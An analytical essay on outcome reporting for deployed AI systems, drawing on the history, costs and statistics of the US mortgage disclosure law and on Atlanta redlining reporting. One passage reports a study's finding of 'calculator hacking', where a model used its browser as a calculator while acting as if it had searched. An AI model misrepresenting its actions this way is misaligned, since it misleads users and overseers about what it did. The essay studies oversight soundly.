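# Mandatory outcome reporting as an oversight tool for deployed AI systems: lessons from mortgage disclosure

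## What outcome reporting is and how the mortgage disclosure law works

Outcome reporting is a legal duty to disclose the results of a system's decisions or actions once the system is in use. The disclosure may be totals for a group or area, or one row for each decision. The duty falls on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system on people or in the world, which is often a different company from the developer that built it. A bank that licenses credit-scoring software is a deployer, and so is a hospital that runs someone else's triage model.

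Outcome reporting is older than the current debate about AI. The US Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 (HMDA) requires mortgage lenders to disclose figures on their lending, and since the early 1990s the public has been able to see the outcomes of individual applications. Loan officers made most of the early decisions by hand. Automated underwriting systems, which take in an application and return a recommendation, later took over much of the work, and the same reporting duty applied to both.

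A development audit is a review of how the developer built and tested a system, including its data, design, documentation and test results. It usually takes place before release, and the auditor can look directly at the variables that drive the system's output. An outcome report can only be written after the system has affected people, but it covers actual applicants and the decisions of staff who followed or overrode the software. The two kinds of document have little information in common. For example, a regulator who wanted to know both how a lender's scoring model weighs income against savings and how many people in a given neighbourhood the lender turned down last year would need the model's technical documentation as well as the lender's HMDA filing.

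In incident reporting, unlike outcome reporting, a firm or a member of the public describes a single event that went wrong, so somebody must first recognise the event as a harm. This works tolerably well for car crashes but badly for loan denials, because an applicant refused unfairly gets much the same letter as one refused for good reason, and neither can see the other's file. Incident reports also lack a denominator, the total number of decisions made, so they can't show how often harm occurs. Forty complaints about a lender mean little unless we know whether it handled four hundred applications or four hundred thousand.

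Oversight can fail because no one notices a harm, no one works out its cause, or no one acts on it. The mortgage record is easier to understand if these failures are kept separate. HMDA mostly affects whether anyone notices a harm.

### A law that supplies data and forbids nothing

HMDA does not restrict whom a lender may refuse or what it may charge. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that now writes the HMDA regulations, calls HMDA a "sunshine statute" in its *Report on the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act Rule Voluntary Review* (2023) and notes that the rule neither prohibits nor restricts any type of mortgage. A lender that denied every Black applicant for a year would still fully comply with HMDA if it reported those denials accurately and on time.

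The duty not to discriminate comes from two other statutes. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 covers housing, including home loans, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 covers credit of every kind. HMDA supplies data to the people who enforce them. Its stated purposes are to help the public judge whether lenders serve the housing needs of their communities, to help officials direct public investment, and to help identify "possible discriminatory lending patterns". A pattern in the data is enough to start an inquiry but not to settle it. According to the CFPB's review, regulators use the data in examinations (routine inspections of a firm's files, models and procedures, which need no prior complaint), in enforcement investigations, and to estimate how much money a lender owes to the borrowers it harmed.

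How much a pattern in mortgage data matters legally depends on what other statutes forbid, and that changed in 2026. Lawyers distinguish disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race, from disparate impact, which means applying a neutral rule that harms one group more and lacks sufficient business justification. In April 2026 the CFPB issued a rule, effective July 21, stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for disparate impact claims. The law firm Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) notes that the agency had already told Congress it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination instead. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement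 Standards* (2026) calls it unclear whether courts will agree with the agency's reading. The rule does not change the Fair Housing Act, under which the Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims in 2015.

The April rule amended the regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act but not HMDA's regulation, so lenders still report the same fields. A gap between two groups' denial rates is natural evidence of disparate impact, but it is at most a reason to investigate intentional discrimination. The same gap could therefore lead to a federal case one year and no action the next.

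### From the lender's register to the public file

Suppose a 41-year-old woman asks a bank in 2025 for $243,700 towards a house worth $305,200. The bank enters her application in its loan/application register, which has one row for each application. A full row now has 110 fields, and 18 of them are about race. The applicant and a co-applicant each have five coded fields, three free-text fields and one field for how the lender obtained the answer.

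Suppose the bank's automated underwriting system recommends approval, but a loan officer denies the application, citing the applicant's debts relative to her income. The bank records the recommendation in one set of fields on the register and the denial and its reason in others. It enters "not applicable" in the price fields because there was no loan. The register also has separate codes for applicants who withdraw, never complete the paperwork, or turn down an approved offer.

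Staff then look up the census tract of the property, run error checks and send the whole register to the regulators by March 1 of the following year. Lenders with at least 60,000 loans and applications a year also file quarterly. Before publication the CFPB strips or blurs part of each row. FFIEC's *Using MLAR Data*, a guide from the council of federal financial regulators that hosts the files (the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council), lists 27 fields that the public version omits and 6 that it coarsens. For the invented applicant the main differences would look like this:

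| Field | Lender's register | Public file |
|---|---|---|
| Application identifier | Unique number | Withheld |
| Dates of application and decision | Exact days | Year only |
| Location of property | Street address and census tract | Census tract |
| Loan amount | $243,700 | $245,000 |
| Property value | $305,200 | $305,000 |
| Age | 41 | 35–44 |
| Race, ethnicity, sex | Full answers | Coded answers, no free text |
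| Income | $84,000 | $84,000 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 43% | 43% |
| Credit score | 688 | Withheld |
| Automated underwriting | System's name and its recommendation | System's name |
| Outcome and reason | Denied, debt-to-income ratio | Denied, debt-to-income ratio |

The public file gives exact debt-to-income ratios from 36 percent up to 50 percent, a range that includes common underwriting cut-offs, and puts the rest in bands. The CFPB's *Disclosure of Loan-Level HMDA Data* (2019) explains the reasoning behind such choices. The agency reads the statute as requiring a balancing test, under which it must alter a field when publishing it would create a privacy risthat the benefits to HMDA's purposes do not justify. A row with an exact date, an address and a loan amount would be easy to match to a named person in county property records. If the row also included a credit score, anyone could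 look up a neighbour's finances.

That protection means regulators can learn more than outsiders about the same denial. An examiner can see that the software recommended approval and a person overruled it, and can search the bank's other rows for white applicants with similar scores and the same recommendation. A journalist who sees a denial with a debt ratio of 43 percent cannot tell whether the credit score was 688 or 540. Statisticians call the difference in an outcome between two groups the raw gap, and what remains after they account for other recorded differences the adjusted gap. Without credit scores, outsiders can make only some of those adjustments.

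Both versions of the row end with the lender's decision, so neither shows whether the borrower later repaid. The data also leave out people who gave up before applying.

The CFPB's *2025 HMDA Data on Mortgage Lending Now Available* explains that anyone can now download the public, modified version of each lender's register, or a single file covering all lenders. Users once had to ask each institution separately. The reporting delay is harder to shorten. Unless the lender is large enough to file quarterly, a decision from January 2025 could reach regulators as late as March 2026, about fourteen months later. That delay is tolerable for a mortgage rule that changes every few years, but an AI developer may replace its model more than once in that time.

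### From area totals to individual records

The HMDA of 1975 required banks and other deposit-taking lenders in metropolitan areas to keep a "disclosure statement" at their offices. The statement gave totals for the mortgage and home improvement loans the lender had made, but no data on individual loans. Congress first enacted the law for four years, extended it several times and made it permanent in 1988. Amendments in 1980 required the FFIEC to collect the statements in one place in each metropolitan area and to compile yearly tables by census tract, with the tracts grouped by income level, racial make-up, location and age of housing.

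Such tables could show that a bank made few loans in mostly Black neighbourhoods, but not why. Few residents might have applied to that bank, or it might have refused many who did. The totals left out applications, so they could not be used to calculate a refusal rate. They also did not record who the borrowers were, so a loan counted in a mostly Black tract might have gone to a white buyer.

In 1989, amid concern about discrimination and the collapse of many savings and loan associations, Congress required lenders to report applications as well as loans, along with each applicant's race, sex and income. The Federal Reserve Board, which wrote the HMDA rules at the time, had lenders file this data for each application on the register described above, and added detecting discrimination to the law's official purposes. The FFIEC decided to publish the individual rows after deleting the application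 number and two dates. The first release, in October 1991, let the public see each lender's denial rates by race. A year later, Congress ordered lenders to give their registers to anyone who asked.

The most important change to HMDA for anyone designing a similar duty for AI was the move from aggregate data (totals) to record-level data (one row for each application). Readers of a table of totals can answer only the questions its layout allows. For example, they cannot tell from one table of denials by race and another by income whether high-income Black applicants fared worse than low-income white ones. With rows, they can make that comparison, or one that nobody had thought of when the lenders filed, and can join the rows to census figures or other outside data. They can also compute totals from rows, but not the reverse. Totals do have the advantage of revealing less about individuals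 and about a firm's business. But proposals for AI reporting often require only totals, and a regime built that way would resemble the HMDA of 1980, before the move to record-level data, more than that of 1991.

What lenders had to report kept changing after that, mostly because the market had changed. During the 1990s, a large market developed for subprime loans, which are expensive loans for borrowers with weak credit histories. A person whom a bank would once have refused might now get a loan at a high price, and this would look like a success in a register that recorded only approvals and denials. The Board amended its rules in 2002, and from 2004 lenders had to report how far the interest rate exceeded a benchmark for loans above a set price. Researchers could then study who paid more as well as who was turned down. The addition was still small, because lenders did not have to report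 prices for cheaper loans, or credit scores for any loan, which would have helped explain the prices.

The larger expansion followed the mortgage crisis that began in 2007. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress's overhaul of financial regulation, required new fields and told the new CFPB to write the rules. The agency finished its main rule, *Home Mortgage Disclosure (Regulation C)* (2015), and lenders began to collect most of the new data in 2018. The register grew from 35 fields to 110. It now included the applicant's credit score, the debt-to-income ratio, the ratio of debt to property value, the automated underwriting result and the price of every loan. Lenders also had to report the reason for a denial, which had been optional. The expansion also covered home equity lines of credit, which hardly any lender had reported before. In its review, the CFPB estimates that HMDA captured about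 80 percent of them from 2018 to 2020.

Eight years passed between the statute and the first data, even though the regulator had an existing system to build on. Congress named the credit score in the statute, but the CFPB added the debt ratio and the automated underwriting result under its discretionary powers. Those two fields are the closest to what an overseer of an AI system would want, and later leaders of the agency could in principle remove them by writing a new rule.

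### Who reports in 2026 and what it costs

A bank, savings association or credit union must collect HMDA data in 2026 if it passes an asset test and a volume test, has an office in a metropolitan area, and meets a few other conditions. The CFPB's *Home Mortgage Disclosure (Regulation C) Adjustment to Asset-Size Exemption Threshold* (2026) sets the asset test at more than $59 million at the end of 2025. To pass the volume test, a lender must have made at least 25 ordinary mortgage loans, or opened at least 200 lines of credit secured on a home, in both 2024 and 2025. Mortgage companies that take no deposits face the same volume test but no asset test. Many smaller banks and credit unions are allowed to leave out most of the newer data fields.

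The FFIEC (2026) counted 4,782 reporting institutions for 2025. The National Community Reinvestment Coalition, an advocacy group, put the number of applications that year at 13.5 million (NCRC (2026)), about half the 26.2 million in 2021, when interest rates were at pandemic lows. The CFPB's review found that the HMDA data included between 93 and 97 percent of ordinary first mortgages from 2015 to 2019.

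The same review estimated the cost of reporting by multiplying the hours staff spend on 18 separate tasks by a compliance officer's wage. It did this for three representative lenders, ranging from one that types its entries in by hand to one with linked, largely automatic systems. The added cost comes from the rules that took effect mainly in 2018.

| Representative lender | Applications a year | Earlier cost per application | Added cost | New total |
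|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 50 | $50 | $42 | $92 |
| Moderately complex | 1,000 | $33 | $11 | $45 |
| Large and complex | 50,000 | $6.50 | $0.47 | $7 |

The simple lender spends about $4,600 a year on reporting and the large one about $350,000. Most of the difference per application comes from scale and automation. Training, audits and preparation for examinations cost about the same whether a lender's register has 50 rows or 500, and an extra field costs almost nothing once software fills in the register. The CFPB estimated the variable part of the increase at $26 per application for the simple lender and two cents for the large one. A company whose AI system already logs every decision would presumably have a cost closer to two cents, if it also has the facts about the people affected, such as race, that lenders have to ask for specially.

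Across the whole market, the newer rules added about $67.3 million in running costs in 2018. Nearly half of that, $30.4 million, came from reporting lines of credit that lenders had not reported before. The review's figures for all groups of lenders add up to a total running cost for HMDA of roughly $193 million that year.

Neither sum includes start-up costs, which were much larger. In 2015 the agency estimated one-time costs for new software, retraining and legal advice at between $177 million and $326.6 million a year when spread over five years. A new reporting regime for AI would also begin with start-up costs, so the small running costs of established mortgage lenders are a poor guide to its cost.

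These are an agency's estimates of the burden of its own rule, and it checked them against only a few interviews and a round of public comments. The lenders it interviewed mostly gave similar figures. The smallest, with 300 to 500 applications a year, reported a cost of $125 per application, of which almost $90 went to an outside firm that audited its data. The official notice on the filing website, FFIEC's *Paperwork Reduction Act*, gives averages of 161 to 9,000 hours per response, depending on the institution's size.

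Small lenders remain unhappy with the reporting requirements. *Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (Regulation C)* (2026), a letter to the CFPB from their trade body, America's Credit Unions, describes staff who reconcile dozens of entries across several systems and keep updating them long after the credit decision. The trade body wants a shorter list of fields, close to the one before 2018, and a threshold raised from 25 loans to at least 500. The CFPB raised the threshold to 100 loans in 2020, but a federal court struck that down in 2022, finding, among other faults, that the agency had overstated the savings and had not properly measured how much data the public would lose.

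## What outcome data can show in principle, with worked numbers

Suppose a bank receives 1,000 mortgage applications from white applicants in a year and 200 from Black applicants. It denies 100 of the white applicants (10 percent) and 36 of the Black applicants (18 percent). The denial rate for Black applicants is close to the one that *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) reports for the US market in 2018 and 2019. Because the bank is imaginary, we can decide how it really treats applicants and then check whether its outcome data would reveal that.

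### The raw gap and the four-fifths rule

The raw gap is 8 percentage points. Luck could account for some of it, because even a bank that treated everyone alike would see its denial rates move about from year to year with the people who happened to apply. The standard error measures how large such accidental differences usually are:

√(0.10 × 0.90 / 1,000 + 0.18 × 0.82 / 200) ≈ 0.029, or 2.9 percentage points

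The gap is 2.8 times its standard error. By convention, a gap is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5 percent of the time, which corresponds to about twice the standard error. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as this one less than 1 percent of the time. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 14 points, so the bank almost certainly has a gap, but its size is uncertain.

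Most of that uncertainty comes from the smaller group. Even with a million white applicants, the standard error would only fall to 2.7 points. At a bank a tenth of the size, with 20 Black applicants, the standard error would be 9.1 points, and the same 8-point gap could easily be due to chance. The formula also assumes that decisions are independent. If the bank installed a scoring model in June that misread one kind of income, dozens of denials might share a cause, and the real uncertainty would exceed 2.9 points.

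Another common measure is the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's rate of favourable outcomes divided by the comparison group's. The bank approves 82 percent of Black applicants and 90 percent of white applicants, so its ratio is 0.82/0.90, or 0.91. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US employment discrimination law, and three other agencies adopted a rule of thumb for hiring that a ratio below four-fifths would generally be treated as evidence of adverse impact. The bank would fail this test only if its Black approval rate fell below 72 percent, which means a denial rate above 28 percent.

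The rule is lenient here because the bank approves most applicants. The same figures look much worse when measured by denials, because Black applicants are 1.8 times as likely to be denied. Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, compare an employer that hires 2 percent of white and 1.5 percent of Black applicants with one that hires 90 and 73 percent. The first employer fails the rule over a half-point difference, while the second passes despite a 17-point difference. They also point out that the rule was never law. Courts have generally declined to use it as the test of disparate impact, yet vendors of scoring software, including some in consumer finance, still cite it as a sign of compliance.

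The 1978 guidelines allow exceptions to the rule. A smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and a larger one may not count if the numbers are small. The guidelines' future is doubtful. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) has concluded that they adopt an unconstitutional reading of the employment statute. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC was projected to rescind its interpretive portions of the guidelines in November 2026, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review.

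Statistical significance cannot replace the rule, because it depends heavily on the number of decisions. A deployer with a thousand times as many decisions as the bank would have a standard error of about 0.09 points, so a gap of 0.2 points would count as significant. Raghavan and Kim note that a significant result can reflect a large sample as much as discriminatory behaviour. Courts therefore tend to consider the size of a gap as well as its significance, and a regulator reading reports from a large AI deployer would have to do the same.

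### When the records include credit scores

The next version of the example adds credit scores, sorted into two bands. The bank denies 30 percent of applicants with low scores and 5 percent of those with high scores, whatever their race. Of its Black applicants, 52 percent have low scores, compared with 20 percent of its white applicants.

| Score band | White applicants | White denials | Black applicants | Black denials | Denial rate |
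|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 200 | 60 | 104 | 31 | 30% for both |
| High | 800 | 40 | 96 | 5 | 5% for both |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 200 | 36 | 10% and 18% |

The gap within each score band is zero, so the adjusted gap is also zero. The raw gap comes entirely from the mix of scores. The share of applicants with low scores differs by 32 percentage points, and a low score raises the denial rate by 25 percentage points, which produces a gap of 0.32 × 0.25 = 0.08, or 8 percentage points. The public mortgage file omits credit scores, so someone using it would see the raw gap but could not calculate the adjusted one.

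This calculation assumes that two bands are enough to make the applicants within each band comparable. If the Black applicants in the low band had better scores than the white applicants, equal denial rates would mean that the bank was treating the Black applicants worse. Finer bands would help, but the bank also considers factors that no register records. A factor that influences decisions, differs between the groups and is missing from the data is an omitted variable, and it can create a false gap or hide a real one. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, call this bias "the rule rather than the exception", because hardly anyone can measure everything relevant to a decision.

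An analyst can at least calculate how strong an omitted variable would have to be to explain a gap. Suppose the bank's denial rate was 2 percentage points higher for Black applicants than for white applicants in both bands. Having almost no savings left after the down payment could explain all of that gap if it raised the chance of denial by 20 points and were 10 points more common among Black applicants than among white applicants with similar scores (0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02). This assumes that low savings raise the chance of denial equally for both groups. Judging whether such a factor is plausible takes knowledge of banking. In *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending*, Lewis-Faupel and Tenev (2024) asked whether an unobserved factor could explain the gaps that remained in real applications if it were as closely tied to both race and lenders' decisions as credit score is.

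Controlling for as many factors as possible can hide discrimination. Jung and colleagues discuss an argument by the legal scholar Ian Ayres about *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the 1971 Supreme Court case that established disparate impact. The company required a high school diploma for promotion, which shut out most Black employees and had little to do with how well anyone did the job. An analyst who controlled for diplomas would have compared only people with the same schooling, and most of the racial gap would have disappeared, even though the diploma rule caused the harm.

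If the labels in the invented bank's table were changed from "low" and "high" to "neighbourhoods the bank avoids" and "other neighbourhoods", every number could stay the same. The adjusted gap would still be zero, but the bank would be redlining, the practice of refusing loans in minority neighbourhoods. No calculation from the register can distinguish the two cases. A development audit could, if it showed whether the scoring model used the property's location and whether location helped to predict repayment.

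Credit scores are a harder case than diplomas because they do predict repayment. But an accurate low score may still result from earlier discrimination. Bhutta and colleagues note that some of the difference in applicants' measured risk comes from unequal treatment elsewhere, such as in the labour market, and they deliberately exclude it from their definition of lender discrimination. That is reasonable for a study of disparate treatment. Someone looking for disparate impact would also want to see the gap before adjusting for risk, and to know how much of the weight lenders give the score is justified by how well it predicts repayment.

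Jung and colleagues propose a way to decide how much weight to give a control. They use everything known about a person to estimate the relevant risk, such as the chance of default, and then compare people with the same estimated risk, so a factor counts only as far as it predicts the outcome. They applied this to 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York between 2008 and 2011, comparing people with the same estimated chance of carrying a weapon. Officers searched Black and Hispanic people more often than white people, and the disparities were substantially larger than in an ordinary regression with every available control. But the method requires data on outcomes, and HMDA records end at the lender's decision.

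### People who never apply

Both gaps describe only the people who applied. Bhutta and colleagues explain that before applying, a borrower usually contacts a lender, and a loan officer or an online algorithm quickly checks their credit score and stated income. Someone with weak figures may never apply. If lenders treat customers differently by race at this stage, the discrimination happens before there is an application to record.

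Suppose the bank's officers persuade 80 of the 104 low-score Black customers not to apply, while they help white customers with the same scores to apply. That leaves 24 low-score and 96 high-score Black applicants. Twenty percent of Black applicants then have low scores, the same share as among white applicants, and the bank denies 10 percent of Black and white applicants alike. Now suppose another bank treats everyone the same and runs an outreach programme that brings in 100 extra Black applicants, all with low scores.

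| Invented bank | Black applicants | Black denial rate | Raw gap | Adverse impact ratio | Black approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 200 | 18% | 8 points | 0.91 | 164 |
| Discourages 80 people | 120 | 10% | 0 points | 1.00 | 108 |
| Recruits 100 people | 300 | 22% | 12 points | 0.87 | 234 |

The discriminating bank has a perfect record on every measure of denials, including the adjusted gap. The bank that recruited has the worst record, though it lent to 70 more Black households than the original bank. Both results assume that the people who left or joined would have been denied at the same 30 percent rate as other low-score applicants. The 1978 hiring guidelines allowed for both cases by telling agencies to consider whether an employer had discouraged applicants or specially recruited them.

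Outcome data can still offer a clue, because the number of Black applicants fell from 200 to 120. A regulator could compare that count with earlier years, with other banks in the same area, or with the local population. Each comparison requires a different assumption about how many people would have applied if the bank had treated them fairly, and a strong competitor nearby could produce the same drop. To test for discouragement, Bhutta and colleagues had to go beyond HMDA to a separate national database of mortgages. Discouragement also differs from deliberate misreporting. A bank breaks the reporting law if it leaves a denial off its register, but it has no application to record when a discouraged customer never applies.

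### Default rates and the marginal borrower

The economist Gary Becker suggested looking at what happens after approval. If a bank holds Black applicants to a higher standard, the ones it approves should default less often than white borrowers. This comparison, called the outcome test, appeals to anyone without access to applicants' credit scores because it seems to need no controls.

The outcome test can give the wrong answer even with simple numbers. Suppose the invented bank approves everyone whose chance of default is below 10 percent and estimates those chances accurately. Its borrowers are either safe, with a 2 percent chance of default, or borderline, with an 8 percent chance. Of its 900 white borrowers, 675 are safe and 225 are borderline, so 3.5 percent default on average. Its 164 Black borrowers are split evenly between the two groups, so 5 percent default on average. Under the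 outcome test, the higher default rate implies that the bank favoured Black applicants, although it applied the same cut-off to applicants of every race.

Suppose the bank now discriminates by refusing half of the borderline Black applicants while approving every borderline white one. Its Black borrowers are then 82 safe and 41 borderline, and 4 percent of them default. That remains above the white rate, so the test still suggests leniency towards Black applicants, even though the bank turned 41 of them away because of their race.

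The default rate is an average over all borrowers, but a change in the lending standard affects only marginal borrowers, those close to the cut-off. Two groups can face the same cut-off and still have different default rates. Statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality, and it can also lead to a false accusation of discrimination. In an example from Jung and colleagues, a bank lends to anyone at least 90 percent likely to repay. Every white applicant who qualifies has a 95 percent chance of repaying, and every Black applicant who qualifies has a 99 percent chance. The outcome test therefore indicates discrimination against Black applicants, even though the bank holds both groups to the same standard. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, analysed 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that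 the test can mislead in practice as well as in theory.

Bhutta and colleagues point out that default is also a poor guide to what a lender earns on a mortgage, because the government guarantees so many loans against default and because groups differ in how early they pay off their loans.

Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, combine the two flawed tests. They infer discrimination only if a group has both a lower approval rate and a higher repayment rate. They prove that this inference is correct if one group's share of applicants steadily rises or steadily falls as the estimated chance of repayment increases. This condition roughly holds when lenders find it equally hard to judge risk in both groups. They found that it held approximately in data on online loans, law students' bar exams, bail decisions and police stops.

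The combined test can report discrimination where there is none. In one of their examples, a bank lends to anyone with at least an even chance of repaying, but can tell good risks from bad more easily in one group than in the other. That group has a lower approval rate (38 percent against 50) and a higher repayment rate (67 percent against 62), so the test reports discrimination. The test can also miss real discrimination. When the invented bank refuses the 41 borderline applicants, Black applicants have a lower approval rate but also a lower repayment rate, so the two measures point in opposite directions and the test makes no finding. An examiner with the bank's own risk estimates could detect the discrimination, because the files would show that the bank approved every white applicant with an 8 percent risk but only half of the Black applicants with the same risk.

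### Screening 5,000 lenders

A regulator has to choose which of thousands of lenders to examine. Suppose 5,000 lenders report, slightly more than the number that filed for 2025, and all of them are fair. A test at the 5 percent level will still flag about 250 of them by chance. If the test looks for gaps in either direction, about 125 of those will seem to disfavour Black applicants and the rest will seem to favour them.

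The calculation assumes that every lender has enough applicants for the test to work, and that the regulator has adjusted for everything relevant. The second assumption matters more, because the invented bank treated everyone with the same score alike and its raw gap was still significant. If many fair lenders have a similar mix of applicants, a screen based on raw gaps will flag far more than 250 lenders.

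Suppose instead that 100 of the 5,000 lenders do discriminate, and that the screen catches 80 of them. It will also flag about 245 of the 4,900 fair lenders, so only about one flag in four is correct. The flags would be quite useful for deciding whom to examine, since only one in fifty lenders picked at random would be discriminating, but they would be a bad basis for publishing a list of offenders.

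A stricter test produces fewer false flags but misses more real cases. To keep the chance of any false flag among 5,000 fair lenders below 5 percent, a regulator could test each lender at the 0.001 percent level. A gap would then have to be about 4.4 times its standard error to be flagged. The invented bank's gap was 2.8 times its standard error, so the bank would not be flagged even if discrimination caused the whole gap.

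Repeating the test on the next year's applications is a better defence against bad luck. The test would flag only 12 or 13 of the 5,000 fair lenders in both years, if chance variation in one year is independent of chance variation in the next. But repetition does not help with an omitted variable, which will produce much the same false gap every year.

### A harm that occurs once in 100,000 uses

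Denials are common, and many of the AI failures that worry regulators are rare. Suppose an AI system does something harmful once in every 100,000 uses, and the developer runs 10,000 tests before release. The chance that at least one test shows the harm is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.095, or about 10 percent

If an AI system causes a particular harm once in every 100,000 uses, a developer who runs 10,000 tests before release has about a 90 percent chance of seeing no cases. With no cases in 10,000 tests, the developer could rule out, at 95 percent confidence, only rates above about 3 in 10,000. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case, the developer would need about 300,000 tests. After release, 10 million uses would produce about 100 cases.

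The comparison heavily favours outcome data, but it assumes the tests are a random sample of ordinary use. Good testers look for inputs likely to cause failures. Suppose the harm arises only with one kind of question, which makes up one use in 1,000, and the system fails on one such question in 100. The overall rate is still one in 100,000. A tester who thinks to ask that kind of question needs only about 300 tries for a 95 percent chance of seeing the failure before anyone is hurt, but testing is likely to miss it if nobody thinks to ask.

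Researchers have also found ways to estimate rare harms with fewer tests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured how likely each test query was to produce a harmful answer, including queries that hadn't yet produced one, and extrapolated from the riskiest. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true risk. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sampled from a deliberately unsafe model, which misbehaves more often, and corrected for the difference. The results of such methods still depend on the tester's starting queries. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) reports that estimates of one severe behaviour, excessive use of computing resources,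 varied substantially with the set of prompts.

OpenAI has compared forecasts of this kind with what happened after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted the misbehaviour. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the later rate. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4 and later measured 35.2. Only data from actual use could have shown how far off this forecast was. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated setting and the real one.

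The 100 cases in 10 million uses appear in outcome data only if somebody recognises and records them. If users recognise one case in five and report one in ten of those, the deployer hears of two, an apparent rate of one in 5 million. Another deployer of the same system, whose users recognise half the cases and report half of those, would record 25 and look more than twelve times as dangerous. A mortgage lender can record every denial because the lender makes the decision itself. When a chatbot gives bad medical advice, the deployer's log contains the conversation, but nothing in it marks the advice as bad.

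Deployers can search their logs instead of waiting for complaints, but they seldom read everything. Williams and colleagues checked a sample of about 700,000 replies from real use for new kinds of misbehaviour. They assumed that their audit would catch anything that appeared at least ten times, and calculated that they could reliably detect only problems more common than about one reply in 35,000. A harm that occurs in one reply in 100,000 would appear about seven times in such a sample, so the audit could not be relied on to catch it.

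Searching all 10 million uses would require software, and when harms are rare, its false alarms can outnumber the real cases. If the software caught all 100 real cases but also wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless uses, it would produce about 1,000 false alarms. Staff would have to read about 1,100 conversations to find the 100 real cases, and a deployer that reported the number of flagged conversations without this review would report about 11 times the true number of cases.

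## What the public mortgage records revealed

The earliest HMDA disclosures gave only the number and value of loans in each census tract. In the mid-1970s, community groups in Chicago and other cities were campaigning against banks that took deposits from older city neighbourhoods and lent the money elsewhere. These groups could use the disclosures to map which tracts around a bank's branches received its loans. Senator William Proxmire, who had sponsored HMDA, told the Senate in 1977 that the disclosures left no doubt that redlining existed.

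The maps did not strictly prove that, because they showed where banks lent but not why. But the Community Reinvestment Act (CRA), which Congress passed later that year, did not depend on a bank's motives. It requires banks and savings associations to help meet the credit needs of their whole communities, including poorer neighbourhoods, and a map is good evidence of whether they do.

Regulators enforced the new duty lightly. Dedman (1988), in *Atlanta blacks losing in home loans scramble*, reported that they were giving passing grades to 98 percent of institutions and that the agency heads had admitted to Congress that they should have done better. By then, lenders had been publishing their tract totals for more than ten years.

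### "The Color of Money"

For a series called "The Color of Money", Atlanta Journal-Constitution reporter Bill Dedman used a freedom of information request to get a computer tape of the reports that Atlanta's banks, savings and loan associations and large credit unions had filed for 1981 to 1986. The tape covered about 109,000 loans worth $6.2 billion. *How study of home loans in metro Atlanta was carried out* (Dedman, 1988) explains how he and his colleagues matched the tape with census data and chose neighbourhoods to compare. They counted a tract as white or Black only if at least 80 percent of its residents were in that group. They dropped any tract where the number of houses had grown by 10 percent or more, because new suburbs need many mortgages and most of those around Atlanta were white. That left 64 middle-income tracts, of which 39 were white, 14 Black and 11 integrated.

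In 1984 banks and savings associations made 4.0 times as many loans per 1,000 single-family homes in the white tracts as in the Black ones. The ratio rose to 4.7 in 1985 and 5.4 in 1986.

Bankers replied that more homes changed hands in white areas. Dedman checked the property records for 16 of the neighbourhoods and found the bankers partly right, since homes in the white areas sold twice as often. But banks and savings associations made 35 percent of the home loans in the middle-income white areas and only 9 percent in the middle-income Black areas. Because these are shares of the loans buyers took out, the difference in sales cannot explain the gap. Most of the other loans in Black areas came from mortgage companies and finance companies, which did not yet have to report and which, according to lenders, commonly charged more. The series was therefore strong evidence that banks made few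 of the loans in Black neighbourhoods, but much weaker evidence that people there could not borrow at all.

The bankers also suggested that few Black people applied. The law did not yet require lenders to publish application figures, and only two of the 88 institutions in the study volunteered them.

| Lender | White applications | White rejection rate | Black applications | Black rejection rate |
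|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia Federal, 1987 | 4,990 | 5% | 238 | 21% |
| Fulton Federal, 1985–1987 | 12,543 | 10% | 1,022 | 36% |

Black applicants were rejected more often, but this accounts for little of the difference in lending. If Georgia Federal had rejected Black applicants at the same rate as white applicants, it would have turned away about 40 fewer people in a year when it accepted more than 4,700 white applicants. The small number of Black applicants mattered far more. Estate agents in Black neighbourhoods told Dedman that they often did not send buyers to banks, because the banks had been unresponsive and did not seek their business. The bankers blamed the agents for sending so few buyers.

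*Feds* (Dedman, 1988) reports that four federal agencies checked the series at Proxmire's request and wrote to Congress in September that its statistics were correct. The agencies also stressed that the patterns alone did not prove discrimination. They suggested that sending Black and white testers with identical finances to the same lenders could show whether there was discrimination, but none urged anyone to do it. The agencies had received few complaints from individuals and had substantiated no recent complaint of racial discrimination in Atlanta mortgage lending, so a regulator who relied on complaints would have had no reason to look at Atlanta.

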